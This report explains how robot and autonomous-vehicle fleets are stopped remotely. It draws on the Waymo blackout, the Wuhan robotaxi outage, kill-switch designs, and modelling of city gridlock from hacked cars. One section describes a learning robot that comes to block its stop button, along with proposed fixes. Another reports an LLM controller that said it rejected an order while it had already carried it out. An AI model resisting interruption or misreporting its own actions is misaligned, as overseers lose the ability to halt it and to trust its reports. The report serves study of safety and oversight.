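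City staff had trouble reaching anyone at Waymo who could get stalled cars moved. Emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes. *Waymos Are a Huge Drain on Public Resources* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that a city spokesperson told Fast Company most of that call was spent on hold. It also cites the magazine's finding that calls from the city's traffic centre about stalled Waymo cars had averaged about 20 minutes since 2024, so the hotline was slow even before the blackout.

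Mass Transit's *CA: Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026) reconstructs the evening from the mayor's text messages. At 4 p.m., Waymo told a newspaper that it was still serving the city. At 5:46 p.m., Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, that a car was keeping a fire engine from reaching an active fire. Waymo paused its service at 6 p.m., but the mayor apparently didn't find out right away. At 8:24 p.m., Mawakana wrote that the reported locations were clear and that every car had pulled over or was returning to base.

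Waymo's managers told the supervisors that they hadn't paused sooner because they wanted passengers to reach their destinations and because the power company's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic. Both reasons are understandable, but they show that deciding to halt a fleet can take much longer than deciding what to do with one car. A manager has to weigh certain disruption now against harm that may not happen, often with a poor forecast.

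Waymo then sent its cars an update with information about regional power outages, so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. It also told the supervisors that it had given its hotline staff more training and set up a system for handling the most urgent problems first. It would not say how long its cars had obstructed traffic, or when it would have enough capacity to respond faster.

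Fewer confirmation requests should shorten the queue in the next blackout. But a person will also check fewer of the cars' decisions, so the change is safe only if the cars judge dark intersections well by themselves. The change also won't help much in a different kind of emergency. Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, said an earthquake would have been a problem, according to Cyprus Mail. In the same report, Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the American road safety regulator, called for rules that guarantee backup remote staff for catastrophic failures.

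### When human help makes things worse

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car's software prompted a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals, and the assistant answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, but hit nobody. This account comes from the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), which does not yet give a cause.

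Neither a slow connection nor the lack of an American driving licence seems likely to explain the mistake, though Markey's office asks about both. The stop arms stayed out long enough that a delay of a fraction of a second should not have mattered, and the assistant worked at one of Waymo's American centres.

The office has a stronger case when it questions the companies' assurance that their cars will ignore dangerous advice. A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist in the way, but it is harder for the car to reject an answer when it requested help because its own software was unsure. In this case, the car had correctly stopped before the person's answer set it moving again.

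Correct advice can also cause trouble if it comes in the wrong order. When robotaxis block each other, one particular car may have to move before the others can leave. Stanford CIS points out that this is difficult if remote assistance treats each car as a separate case. An assistant who sees only one car might send it into the gap that another car needs.

Acting too early can do similar harm to robots that move as a group. For example, 50 drones changing from a line into a circle may look disorganised halfway through, and a worried operator may order them back into a line. The drones then have to turn round from scattered positions, and some cross paths. They would have completed the circle if the operator had waited another 20 seconds. But if a fault has scattered the drones, waiting uses up 20 seconds of the intervention time, and the two situations may look the same on the operator's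 screen.

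## Kill switches and remote stop commands

A kill switch is a control that halts a robot or fleet whatever its normal software is doing. Many stop buttons don't meet that definition, because they rely on the robot's normal software to receive the command and carry it out.

### Four ways to stop a robot

A stop can cut power to the motors, block the signal that drives them, or withdraw the robot's permission to continue. Cutting power depends least on software, but it isn't always safe, since a humanoid without power may fall on somebody. Withdrawing permission allows a gentler stop, but only if the software that carries it out still works.

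| Kind of stop | What it cuts | Who can use it | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button on the robot | Usually motor power | Anyone within arm's reach | Nobody is near, or the robot is too dangerous to approach |
| Radio stop nearby | Motor power or the movement signal | Whoever holds the transmitter | Distance, thick walls, jamming |
| Cloud command | Permission to move | The operator's staff, or a thief with their login | A lost connection, or faulty or hijacked software |
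| Heartbeat | Permission or power, once the signal ends | Whoever controls the signal | A forged signal, or a broken timer on the robot |

One robot can combine several stop mechanisms. *Athena* (Fabian, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) describes a tracked rescue robot from the Technical University of Darmstadt. Buttons on the robot's arm are wired to a circuit board that controls power to its motors, and pressing one cuts that power even if the board's processor has failed.

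Athena's operator can also carry a handheld transmitter. Its main button cuts the motor power, and another triggers a "soft" stop that leaves the power on. The parts for the transmitter and receiver cost about €83, and the range is roughly 20 metres with obstacles in the way or more than 70 metres in the open. The transmitter also provides a heartbeat by repeating its state 20 times a second over two short-range radio links and about 9 times a second over a slower link called LoRa. If all three links are silent for 300 milliseconds, the robot automatically cuts the motor power.

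Fabian and colleagues switched the remote stop 1,000 times in each of five settings. At 12 metres with a clear view, the signal took 8 milliseconds on average and never more than 29. The average was also 8 milliseconds through a glass door and past a pillar, although the slowest signal past the pillar took 113. A building wall raised the average to 33 milliseconds and the maximum to 128. With only LoRa switched on, the average was 249 milliseconds and the maximum 268.

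The test timed the power coming back on rather than going off, because leftover voltage would have blurred the measurement. The results therefore show how fast the command travels, but not how long the robot takes to stop. At its top speed of 1.5 metres per second, Athena would cover 45 centimetres in 300 milliseconds.

*AutoRally* (Goldfain, Drews and colleagues, 2018) describes a remote stop for a group of driverless trucks. The team at Georgia Tech had six AutoRally trucks, each one-fifth scale, weighing almost 22 kilograms and able to reach 90 km/h. A base station sends a stop-or-go message five times a second to every truck in radio range, so one button can stop them all. At top speed, a truck travels 5 metres between messages.

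This group stop relies on software on each truck, which has to receive the message and act on it. The software uses the latest message from each sender, so a truck that drove out of range while it had permission to move might keep moving. A separate relay on each truck guards against this by disconnecting the throttle signal when the link to that truck's handheld transmitter fails. Goldfain and colleagues acknowledge that AutoRally has no true emergency stop. Equipment to cut power to the motors and steering would have been too big and expensive for the truck and would have used too much power.

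### When the command goes through a language model

Some newer robots take spoken orders through a large language model, which interprets the words and calls the robot's functions. If "stop" is also processed by the model, it can arrive very late. Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus (2026), in *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, tested four models as controllers for a Unitree G1 humanoid. They ran 40 sessions of 100 typed commands each, using invented sensor readings instead of a physical robot.

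One safety rule required the robot to stop moving when its camera disconnected, and the test allowed 500 milliseconds. The three cloud models had median response times of 3.7 to 5.9 seconds per command, depending on the model and how much of the conversation it received each time. A humanoid walking at 1 metre per second would cover roughly 4 to 6 metres in that time. With the full conversation, one command in twenty to GPT-4o-mini took 13 seconds or more. A small model on a local computer, with no network delay, had medians of 1.3 to 1.8 seconds but broke the safety rules far more often than the cloud models.

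The models could also fail to carry out a stop. In one case, a person was 0.6 metres away and the rules capped the robot's speed at 30%. GPT-4o-mini replied that it was rejecting an order to move forward at 50% speed, but it had already called the movement function at that speed. In an early run, Gemini 2.5 Flash called the stop function hundreds of times without finishing its reply, which left the simulated robot unresponsive. A robot in that state may be standing still, but it can't obey an order to back away from someone it has trapped.

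Larger or newer models may follow the rules better than these small ones, but they would also have to be much faster. Even the fastest median response time in the cloud was over seven times the permitted 500 milliseconds. Bajrami and colleagues recommend that fixed monitoring software on the robot handle urgent stops, and that language models handle only decisions that can wait for a conversation. That seems right however good the model is, because a kill switch that relies on the main AI system to interpret the command will fail when that system is the problem.

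### Reaching the last robots

A stop command sent from the cloud can reach robots anywhere with an internet connection, but it will miss some of them. If it reaches 99.9% of a million robots, 1,000 keep running.

Sending the command again helps only if the failures are random. If each attempt independently missed 0.1% of the robots, a second attempt would leave about one running. But a robot that is in a basement, or has a broken modem or hijacked software, will probably miss both. If 900 of the 1,000 robots missed by the first attempt have problems like these, about 900 will still be running however often the operator repeats the command.

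Testing can't easily rule out that a few robots will fail to stop. Even if all 5,000 of Athena's test switches succeeded, a true failure rate of about 0.06% would still be statistically plausible. That rate would be excellent for one robot, but in a fleet of a million it would leave about 600 running after a stop command.

A heartbeat signal can stop robots that a remote stop command can't reach. Each signal from the operator's server restarts a timer on the robot, and the robot stops if the timer runs out. To halt the fleet, the operator stops sending the signal. A robot that has lost its connection, such as one in a basement, also stops because it can't receive the signal. Robots keep running only if their timer is faulty or disabled, or if they receive a forged signal.

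The length of the timer strongly affects how often robots stop by accident. Suppose that a million robots should each receive a signal every second and that the network randomly loses 1% of the signals. If a robot stops after three missed signals in a row, these random losses will stop about one robot per second across the fleet. If the limit is five, they will stop about nine robots a day. Real networks lose signals in clusters, for example when a car enters a tunnel, so a practical timer might have to run for minutes.

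But a longer timer makes the stop slower. In the closed-lane example, the stop command took 1 second to arrive and left a margin of 1.5 seconds. If the car had to wait for a five-second heartbeat timer, the margin would be minus 2.5 seconds. A fleet therefore needs a direct command to stop most robots quickly and a heartbeat timer to make sure the others eventually stop.

A heartbeat also turns a network outage into a mass stop, because a robot that loses the signal stops whether its operator has withdrawn permission or the mobile network has failed. During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo cars waiting for advice blocked an ambulance and fire engines. If every car had depended on a heartbeat and the city's mobile network had failed, all of them would have stopped wherever they were when their timers ran out. An attacker could cause the same kind of mass stop by jamming the signal.

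Remote operators couldn't quickly drive all the vehicles on a large city's roads out of the way. Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, imagines that automated systems do all the driving in the United States. If each vehicle needed five minutes of help every 397 hours, about 19,000 remote operators working in shifts could support the whole country. But Boston alone has an average of about 147,000 vehicles moving at any moment. If they all needed a remote driver at once, the entire national workforce could help only 13% of them, even with every shift on duty.

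Designers can reduce false stops by sending the heartbeat over several independent networks, as Athena does with its three radio links. They can also have a car leave the road before it stops, although this gives a faulty or hijacked car more time to do harm. How long the timer should run depends on whether it is worse to stop unnecessarily or to stop too late. A short timer makes sense for a warehouse robot, where an unnecessary stop delays some parcels, but less sense for a driverless ambulance, where one could kill someone.

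### A switch that software cannot override

The main argument for a physical switch is that a heartbeat timer or stop command can fail if an attacker rewrites the software that enforces it. In July 2017, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told American state governors that a fleet-wide hack was one of the biggest concerns for autonomous vehicles. Security Today's *Preventing a “Fleet-wide” Hack is Tesla’s Top Security Priority* (2017) reports his example of a prankster who sends every autonomous Tesla to Rhode Island. According to the car news site Electrek, he wanted people in the car to have "a button that no amount of software can override", which would give them control and cut the car's link to Tesla's servers.

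Electrek's *The Big Tesla Hack* describes how, months before Musk's speech, a hacker named Hughes used flaws in Tesla's servers to gain control over the whole fleet. From his home in North Carolina, he moved a car in California with Summon, a feature that lets a Tesla move without a driver. Tesla fixed the problem overnight and paid Hughes $50,000.

Someone in the car has to press Musk's button, so it would be no use in an empty robotaxi. A passenger in a car without a steering wheel could cut the link but couldn't drive. Cutting the link would also block the company's own stop command, so in a driverless vehicle the button would have to stop the car as well.

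*KILL SWITCH*, a July 2019 report by the American advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, covers ordinary cars with an internet connection. The group worked with car industry engineers, whom it did not name. They preferred to separate the brakes and steering completely from anything connected to the internet, but estimated that it would take about 18 years for half the cars on the road to have this design. In the meantime, they wanted every connected car to have a 50-cent switch that would let the driver physically disconnect it from the internet.

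The report warns that an attack on a single model year from one large carmaker could kill about 3,000 people. It imagines that attackers secretly infect the cars over weeks or months, then disable their brakes and airbags during the evening rush hour. The calculation starts with four assumptions:

deaths per vulnerable car = 80% infected × 7% on the road × 80% crash × 1 death per 200 crashes ≈ 1 in 4,500

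That makes about 670 deaths for 3 million cars. Consumer Watchdog reaches 3,000 by raising the rate to one death per 1,000 cars, because disabled airbags and overwhelmed ambulances would make crashes deadlier. About one crash in 45 would then kill somebody, instead of one in 200. Deadlier crashes are plausible, but the report has no data for the size of the increase, and this adjustment accounts for more than three-quarters of the deaths.

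The 7% is the best supported of the four numbers, since it comes from an estimate that 19 million American vehicles are on the road at the peak. The 80% infection rate and the 80% crash rate are both guesses. The infection rate might be reasonable if attackers controlled the carmaker's update server, but a virus that had to spread from car to car could reach far fewer. As for the crash rate, some drivers in slow traffic would manage to stop with the parking brake. If attackers infected 20% of the cars and 40% of those on the road crashed, the original formula would give about 84 deaths. If several model years shared the flaw, the toll could be several times the report's figure. The estimate shows that one shared flaw could plausibly kill a great many people, but it is too rough to establish whether the number would be closer to 100 or 10,000.

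The switch would do little to prevent those deaths. By the time the brakes failed, the harmful software would already be in the car, and disconnecting the car from the internet wouldn't remove it. The switch could save lives if drivers kept their cars disconnected before the attack, or if the software was waiting for an outside signal. Consumer Watchdog itself sees the switch as most useful for getting traffic moving again afterwards. That would take longer than the report suggests, because someone would first have to find out which cars were infected.

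### The switch as a target

An attacker could use a control that halts a whole fleet to shut down a city's transport. In 2025, the Oslo public transport company Ruter tested a new bus from the Chinese maker Yutong and a three-year-old bus from the Dutch maker VDL. Fortune (2025) reports that Ruter drove them in underground mines to block external signals.

According to Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*, Yutong had direct access to each of its buses for software updates and diagnostics. A Romanian SIM card also connected the battery and power controls to the mobile network. In theory, Yutong could use this connection to stop a bus or make it inoperable. The VDL bus could not receive updates over the air, so it lacked this weakness, but it also couldn't receive an urgent repair that way.

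Some reports claimed more than the test showed. electrive's *Cybersecurity gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses?* (2025) criticises a German outlet for claiming that someone in China could remotely control and stop 850 buses in Norway. Yutong called remote control "technically impossible". In Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company says that it sends updates only with the bus operator's approval and that they don't affect the vehicle's controls.

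These positions can be reconciled. Ruter was worried about somebody disabling a bus, which doesn't require control of the steering. Yutong's approval rule describes how the company uses its access, but doesn't show what someone who stole that access could do. The question matters well beyond Norway because Yutong has about 110,000 buses in 130 countries and regions, according to RSIS (2026), a Singapore research institute. Ruter's test of one bus doesn't show that all of them have the same kind of connection.

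Governments could also misuse remote stop commands. During the search for the Boston Marathon bomber in 2013, residents stayed at home for much of a day at the authorities' request. The lockdown caused an estimated $240 million to $333 million in economic losses, and the operation involved thousands of National Guard troops. Goodall argues that automated vehicles would make such lockdowns much cheaper, so governments might impose them more often, for longer and over wider areas.

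He describes three ways to stop the vehicles without an official kill switch. Authorities could jam the vehicles' wireless connections, although American law forbids state and local governments to do this. They could persuade a few map companies to mark roads as closed or to add a "digital fence" that cars will not cross, whatever their sensors detect. Or they could put out traffic cones and rely on the cars to obey them, but cars do not always do so. Waymo's cars drove into coned-off freeway lanes in the autumn of 2026.

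Companies can make a fleet-wide stop harder to abuse by requiring more than one person to approve it. Suppose a thief has a 1% chance each year of stealing any one manager's digital key, and each manager has a 10% chance of being unreachable in an emergency. If one manager holds the only key, there is a 1% chance each year of a malicious stop and a 10% chance that the fleet can't be stopped in an emergency. Requiring two managers to agree cuts the first risk to 0.01% but raises the second to 19%. If any two of three managers can order the stop, the risks are about 0.03% and 2.8%, both lower than with a single manager.

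These figures assume that the risks are independent. If all three managers kept their keys in the same system, a thief who broke into it could take every key. A second approval also takes time, so it makes sense to let one person stop a single car or all the cars in a small area, and to require two people only for larger stops. Goodall proposes similar limits on governments, including the smallest possible area, outside oversight and emergency powers that expire unless renewed.

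Cryptographic signatures can stop outsiders from forging commands. The operator signs each message with a secret key, and the robot ignores messages without a valid signature. The signed message should include the time, because an attacker could otherwise record a heartbeat and replay it later to keep a robot running. Signatures don't help if somebody steals the key or jams the connection, and attackers can sometimes bypass the signature check. Tesla introduced signatures for its cars' software after researchers at Keen Security Lab hacked a Model S in 2016. According to Consumer Watchdog, the lab showed in 2017 how to bypass them on a Model X.

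A company can also limit the damage from a stolen key by designing the emergency channel so that it can only stop robots. A thief could then use the key to block roads with stopped cars, but not to drive cars into people.

Stop buttons on individual robots are the hardest to abuse on a large scale, because an attacker has to visit each machine. But protesters have immobilised driverless cars by placing a traffic cone on the bonnet, and a public stop button would make this even easier. The risk of such misuse seems acceptable, because the button lets bystanders stop a robot that no remote command can reach.

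### When a learning robot blocks its stop button

The measures so far assume that the robot itself has no reason to avoid a stop. This can change if it keeps learning by trial and error while it works. Riedl and Harrison (2017), in *Enter the Matrix*, explain how, using reinforcement learning, a method in which a system adjusts its behaviour to obtain more of a numerical reward. One version, called Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q of the total future reward for each action *a* in each situation *s*. After every action, it updates the estimate:

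Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × (highest Q in the next situation) − Q(s, a)]

Here *r* is the reward the robot has just received, α determines how quickly it learns, and γ determines how much later rewards count. Suppose a robot earns points for stacking boxes and earns nothing while stopped, and a person sometimes presses its stop button. While trying out random movements, the robot blocks the way to the button. Nobody can interrupt it, so it earns more points than usual, and the update raises the estimate for blocking the way. The robot becomes more likely to do it again, even though nobody programmed it to resist, and even if it has no information about what the button does.

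Riedl and Harrison's simulation illustrates how strong a robot's incentive to disable its stop button can be. A simulated robot on a small grid earned 10 points for each step at its workplace and lost 1 point for each step elsewhere. Without interruptions, it earned 9,967 points in 1,000 steps. When a simulated person began pressing the button after training, it earned only 5,655. It didn't try to disable the button, because it had never learned to connect the button with lost points. A robot that was still learning could gain up to about 4,300 points by disabling the button, and would give up only 11 points for each step it spent away from work to do so.

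Simple ways to keep a robot from learning to avoid being stopped don't work well. Hiding the stop button from its sensors fails because the robot can still learn that locking a certain door leads to more reward. Giving it reward during a stop could make up for what it loses, but too little leaves the incentive to avoid being stopped, and too much teaches it to get itself stopped.

Orseau and Armstrong (2016) proposed changing the learning rule instead. Riedl and Harrison describe the method as a version of Q-learning that prevents rewards received after an interruption from changing the estimates for what the robot did before it. The robot therefore doesn't learn that certain actions lead to a stop that reduces its reward. Orseau and Armstrong proved that this can work, but the method depends on relaxing an added setting slowly enough during learning, and engineers have to find the right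 pace by experiment.

Riedl and Harrison propose hiding the interruption from the learning system. When somebody presses the button, the physical robot halts and a person can steer it to safety. Meanwhile, the learning system receives images and other data from a simulation of the same place, where it continues its task and keeps earning rewards. It therefore has no loss of reward to learn from.

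The system returns to the real world in two steps, because a robot that a person has moved away from its task would lose points on its way back. First, a copy of the system that can't learn guides the physical robot back to its task while the original continues in the simulation. Then, when the robot again reaches a place where it earns the highest reward it has ever received, the original's updated estimates replace the copy's, and learning resumes in the real world.

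Riedl and Harrison's method of switching an interrupted robot into a simulation would be hard to use for a fleet in public places. The simulation has to match each robot's surroundings closely. The robot may learn to avoid the stop button if the task is harder in the simulation, or to press it if the task is easier. Riedl and Harrison tested the idea only on simple grids. The switch also depends on software that a fault or a hijacker could disable. And since the robot learns nothing from the interruption, someone still has to correct the behaviour that made the stop necessary.

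Robots that don't learn while they work can't learn on the job to block stop commands, though they may have learned to do so during earlier training. For robots that keep learning, a heartbeat signal that a person must renew has one advantage over a stop button, because a robot that locked the person out would stop when the renewals ended. The robot could still get more reward by forging the signal, so the timer and the key that verifies the signal need to be in hardware that the learning system cannot change.

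## Bringing a moving robot to a safe stop

A robot that receives a stop command still has to reach a safe state, which can take much longer than stopping. A factory arm can be safe within a second, but a car on a busy road may need more than half a minute to get out of traffic.

### Three kinds of stop

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop for industrial machines. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, a help page from a maker of robot arms, distinguishes them by what happens to the power. In a category 0 stop, the robot loses power immediately. In a category 1 stop, the motors keep power while they brake the robot and lose it once the robot is still. In a category 2 stop, the motors also brake the robot, but the power stays on afterwards.

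In a category 0 stop, the machine's movement is uncontrolled until it comes to rest. According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, each joint brakes as fast as possible, so the arm can leave its programmed path and might hit someone beside it. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on its path. Some machines coast after they lose power, and Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns people to stay out of the area until the movement has ended.

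A category 1 stop requires working motor control. One industrial controller, described in ManualsLib's *Protective stop and emergency stop*, uses the motors to brake the arm and removes their power after about one second.

Another standard, ISO 13850, specifies functional requirements and design principles for emergency stops, according to Schneider Electric. Categories 0 and 1 are suitable for an emergency, but category 2 is not, because the motors could start moving the machine again. *Stop Category*, by the sensor manufacturer wenglor, restricts category 2 to changes of operating mode.

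### Stopping distance

Factories use a formula from the standard ISO 13855 to work out how far a safety sensor, such as a light curtain, must be from a dangerous machine:

S = K × T + C

S is the minimum distance and K is the speed at which a person approaches. T is the time from when the sensor detects the person until the dangerous movement ends. C allows for how far someone can reach past the sensor before it reacts. If K is 1,600 millimetres per second, a brisk walk, and T is 0.5 seconds, K × T is 800 millimetres. If a gentler stop raised T to 1.1 seconds, K × T would be 1,760 millimetres.

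This calculation allows no time for a human decision. If a remote operator had to order the stop and took 3.12 seconds to react, the average for drivers in the simulator experiment described earlier, T would rise from 0.5 to 3.62 seconds. The first term would then be almost 5.8 metres. Few factories could leave that much empty floor around every arm, so the sensor has to trigger the stop directly.

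The formula also assumes that the machine stays in one place, but a mobile robot may be approaching the person. For example, a warehouse carrier travels at 2 metres per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes at 5 metres per second squared. It covers 0.6 metres in the 0.5 seconds it takes to stop. The person walks 0.8 metres in that time, so the two must start at least 1.4 metres apart, plus the allowance C.

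At city speeds, a remotely stopped car can travel farther during the delay before braking than during the braking itself. If a car is travelling at 50 km/h and the human reaction and network delay together take 2.5 seconds, it covers about 35 metres before it begins to brake. Braking at 6 metres per second squared adds about 16 metres, for a total of about 51. At 100 km/h, the distance covered during the delay doubles to about 69 metres, while the braking distance quadruples to about 64.

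### What counts as safe

After those 51 metres, the car is stopped in a traffic lane, where another vehicle may hit it. Suppose another driver comes round a bend at 80 km/h and first sees the stationary car from 60 metres away. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s², the two cars collide at about 47 km/h.

To avoid this, the driverless car has to leave the lane before it stops. If the nearest lay-by is 400 metres away and the car drives there at 40 km/h, the trip takes 36 seconds, while braking in the lane from 50 km/h takes just over two seconds. The car's cameras, steering and driving software must also keep working the whole way. A company therefore has to decide in advance which faults are serious enough to make a car stop in its lane.

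A robot arm bolted to the floor can usually stop safely where it is, because its joints have brakes and it can't fall over. The main exception is an arm that has pinned someone, which may have to move back to release them.

A humanoid needs power to stay upright, so a category 0 stop makes it fall. A category 1 stop does too, unless the robot first sits or kneels in a position it can hold without power. A category 2 stop leaves it standing, but its motors are still powered, and a balance fault could make it lurch. None of the three categories suits a humanoid that has to stop quickly beside a person.

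A drone with rotors has to land to stop safely. If it cuts its power at 60 metres, it hits the ground after about 3.5 seconds at more than 120 km/h, ignoring air resistance. Descending at 2 metres per second takes 30 seconds, and the drone needs somewhere to land other than a road or a crowd. Hovering gives people time to think, but only until the battery runs down.

### The Wuhan outage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, many driverless taxis stopped in traffic in Wuhan, China. They belonged to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu. Apollo Go had more than 1,000 cars in the city, according to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026).

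In a video cited by Reuters, a traffic police officer said at least 100 cars were affected, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. The official police statement did not make the number clear. A later Chinese account, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), estimates 80 to 100.

The police received their first reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026), but some cars had probably stopped earlier. A passenger surnamed Lu said at about 10:40 p.m. that he had been stuck for nearly two hours, so his car stopped at around 8:45.

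Robotaxis are generally designed to pull over when something goes wrong, according to Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026). The Apollo Go cars in Wuhan instead stopped where they were, some in fast lanes or in the middle of elevated roads. TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) reports that the stationary cars led to several rear-end collisions. The police said nobody was injured.

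Many passengers struggled to get help. In City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*, a passenger surnamed Lu describes sitting in the middle of Wuhan's Third Ring Road while lorries sped past on both sides. His video shows the car's emergency line repeatedly disconnecting. He eventually reached a telephone hotline, waited nearly an hour for a specialist who didn't arrive, and then called the police. Officers came with an Apollo Go driver at about 11 p.m. Another passenger, surnamed Zhou, waited an hour and a half for a promised specialist before passing traffic police rescued her.

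Another passenger had much less trouble. According to 金融科技日报's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), a screen in his car displayed a message to stay inside because staff would arrive in about five minutes. After ten minutes he pressed the SOS button, and somebody answered within seconds. He then opened the door and walked away. The doors opened in other cars too, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic, and getting out was little help to those stopped on an elevated road.

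An Apollo Go customer service representative told City News Service that they knew of no widespread malfunction and could look into a problem only with a vehicle number. Staff who can see only one car's record at a time may not realise that a hundred others have stopped.

Police and Apollo Go staff went from car to car, helping passengers out and towing the cars away. According to TechNode, all the stranded passengers were out by the early hours of 1 April.

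### What is known about the cause

The police gave a preliminary finding of "system failure" and said the investigation was continuing. On 2 April, Wuhan's transport bureau said it had begun a full investigation and would publish the results. As of 5 September, Apollo Go had not disclosed the cause or explained what it had changed, according to 金融科技日报.

Many news reports offer a more specific explanation: the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud service and stopped as a precaution. This is plausible, but it started as inference. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports that Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, said a communication breakdown was more likely than a failure of the driving software. Analysts cited by TechNode suggested either a cloud communication problem or a flaw in the algorithms. By July, 凤凰网科技 was presenting the lost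 connection as the established cause, without naming a source.

Passengers' accounts offer some support for this explanation. About half an hour after Lu's car stopped, an automated voice message gave a "network issue" as the cause. A customer service agent also told the passenger who walked away that there was a network fault. But "network" could refer to the mobile network, Baidu's servers or the link between them, and Apollo Go may use the same wording for many problems.

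Lu also told Wang that his car left the main carriageway once the SOS system responded. If he is right, the car could still drive and had been standing in traffic because it lacked an instruction or a better automatic response.

The right remedy depends on the cause. If the cars lost their connection, they need to be able to leave the road without help. If the cloud service mistakenly ordered them to halt, they may also need to check such orders before obeying them. If the driving software failed, it might not have been able to park the cars, so a separate backup system would have to do so.

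A draft Chinese safety standard, completed on 16 June, would require a car to reach a safe stop using its own systems if communication became unstable or remote assistance failed (王, 2026, *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑*). 王 interprets this as, for example, slowing down and pulling over. The definition of a safe stop is crucial because a car could also stop without remote help by halting in the fast lane.

Apollo Go suspended its service across Wuhan on 1 April, and China suspended new permits for autonomous cars, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). The service had resumed in three Wuhan districts by 3 August, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). On 18 August, Apollo Go updated its customer risk notice, which lists network faults, hacking and power failures as known risks that customers accept when they order a ride.

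### How stopped cars could divide a city

The Wuhan outage involved roughly 100 cars in a very large city. *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles* (Vivek, Yanni and colleagues, 2019) models what would happen if hackers disabled many more cars at once. In the model, the hacked cars stop where they are without hitting anything, and other drivers try to get round them.

Vivek and colleagues first simulated a three-lane road, using established rules for how drivers follow each other and change lanes. Traffic stopped completely in about 85% of the simulations. These ranged from no cars disabled to all cars disabled, so the 85% isn't the probability of gridlock in a real attack. Whether traffic stopped depended much more on the number of disabled cars per kilometre than on the number of other cars on the road.

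A road becomes impassable when disabled cars in neighbouring lanes are too close together for another car to steer between them. The model sets this distance at 14 metres between the centres of the two cars. The probability that a road is completely blocked is:

P = 1 − [1 − (s/L)^(ℓ−1) × (2 − s/L)^(ℓ−1)]^((L × ρ)^ℓ)

Here s is the 14-metre distance, L is the length of the road, ℓ is the number of lanes and ρ is the number of disabled cars per kilometre in each lane. One disabled car blocks a single-lane street. On a two-lane road one kilometre long, six disabled cars per lane make 36 possible pairs across the two lanes. Each pair has about a 2.8% chance of being close enough together to block the road, so the formula gives a 64% chance that at least one pair does. With a third lane, three cars have to be close together, one in each lane, and the chance falls to about 15%.

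Vivek and colleagues then applied the formula to a street map of Manhattan. They randomly marked each street as open or blocked, based on its probability of being blocked, and checked which junctions drivers could still reach from each other. With fewer than about 10 disabled cars per kilometre per lane, only small areas were cut off. At about 13, the street network broke into separate pieces, and the two largest were similar in size. Above about 20, almost every street was blocked. Thirteen cars per kilometre per lane is about 10% of the cars that would fit on Manhattan's streets, or about 30% of those on the road in moderate traffic.

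Emergency access followed the same pattern. Below about 10 disabled cars per kilometre per lane, drivers could reach hospitals and fire stations from nearly every junction. Access fell sharply once the network broke up. Above about 30 disabled cars per kilometre per lane, drivers could reach a hospital only from its own junction, even though Manhattan's emergency services are well distributed.

Some neighbourhoods could lose access much earlier. When 2,500 cars were disabled across Manhattan, more than 95% of street connections typically remained open. But in one random run, the same number of cars blocked more than 70% of the roads in the area just south of Central Park.

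Several of the model's assumptions affect how far its results apply. It spreads the disabled cars randomly along each road and assumes equal numbers in every lane, although real cars bunch together. It also leaves out towing, so it describes the immediate aftermath better than the following hours. But it counts a street as open if a single car can get through, however long the queue. In a separate simulation of moving traffic on a similar street grid, traffic slowed even when the number of disabled cars was below the threshold for citywide gridlock. Nobody has been able to check the predictions against a real attack of this size.

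For now, the threshold is more relevant to large carmakers than to robotaxi companies. Even Waymo has only a few thousand cars, spread over several cities. Each of the four largest carmakers accounted for about 10% of the vehicles registered in New York State when Vivek and colleagues did their research. They estimated that disabling one maker's cars at rush hour would have a more than 40% chance of causing citywide disruption, rising to more than 95% with two makers. These estimates are probably too high for a real attack, because they assume that hackers could disable all of a maker's cars, including old ones without an internet connection.

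A much smaller number of cars can still endanger people if they stop in the wrong places, as some did in the San Francisco blackout.

### When a fleet should stop anyway

Stopping every machine at once can cause deaths, even if the stop command works perfectly. It is still the better choice when letting the machines continue would be more dangerous.

Suppose a car halting in its lane has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a death, either through a collision or by delaying an ambulance. Halting 1,000 cars would then cause 0.1 deaths on average. The company could instead give the cars ten minutes to park somewhere safe. If a fault gives each moving car a 1 in 1,000 chance per hour of killing someone, those ten minutes would cause about 0.17 deaths on average, so the cars should halt immediately. If the risk is only 1 in 100,000 per hour, the ten minutes would cause fewer than 0.002 deaths, so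 the cars should park first.

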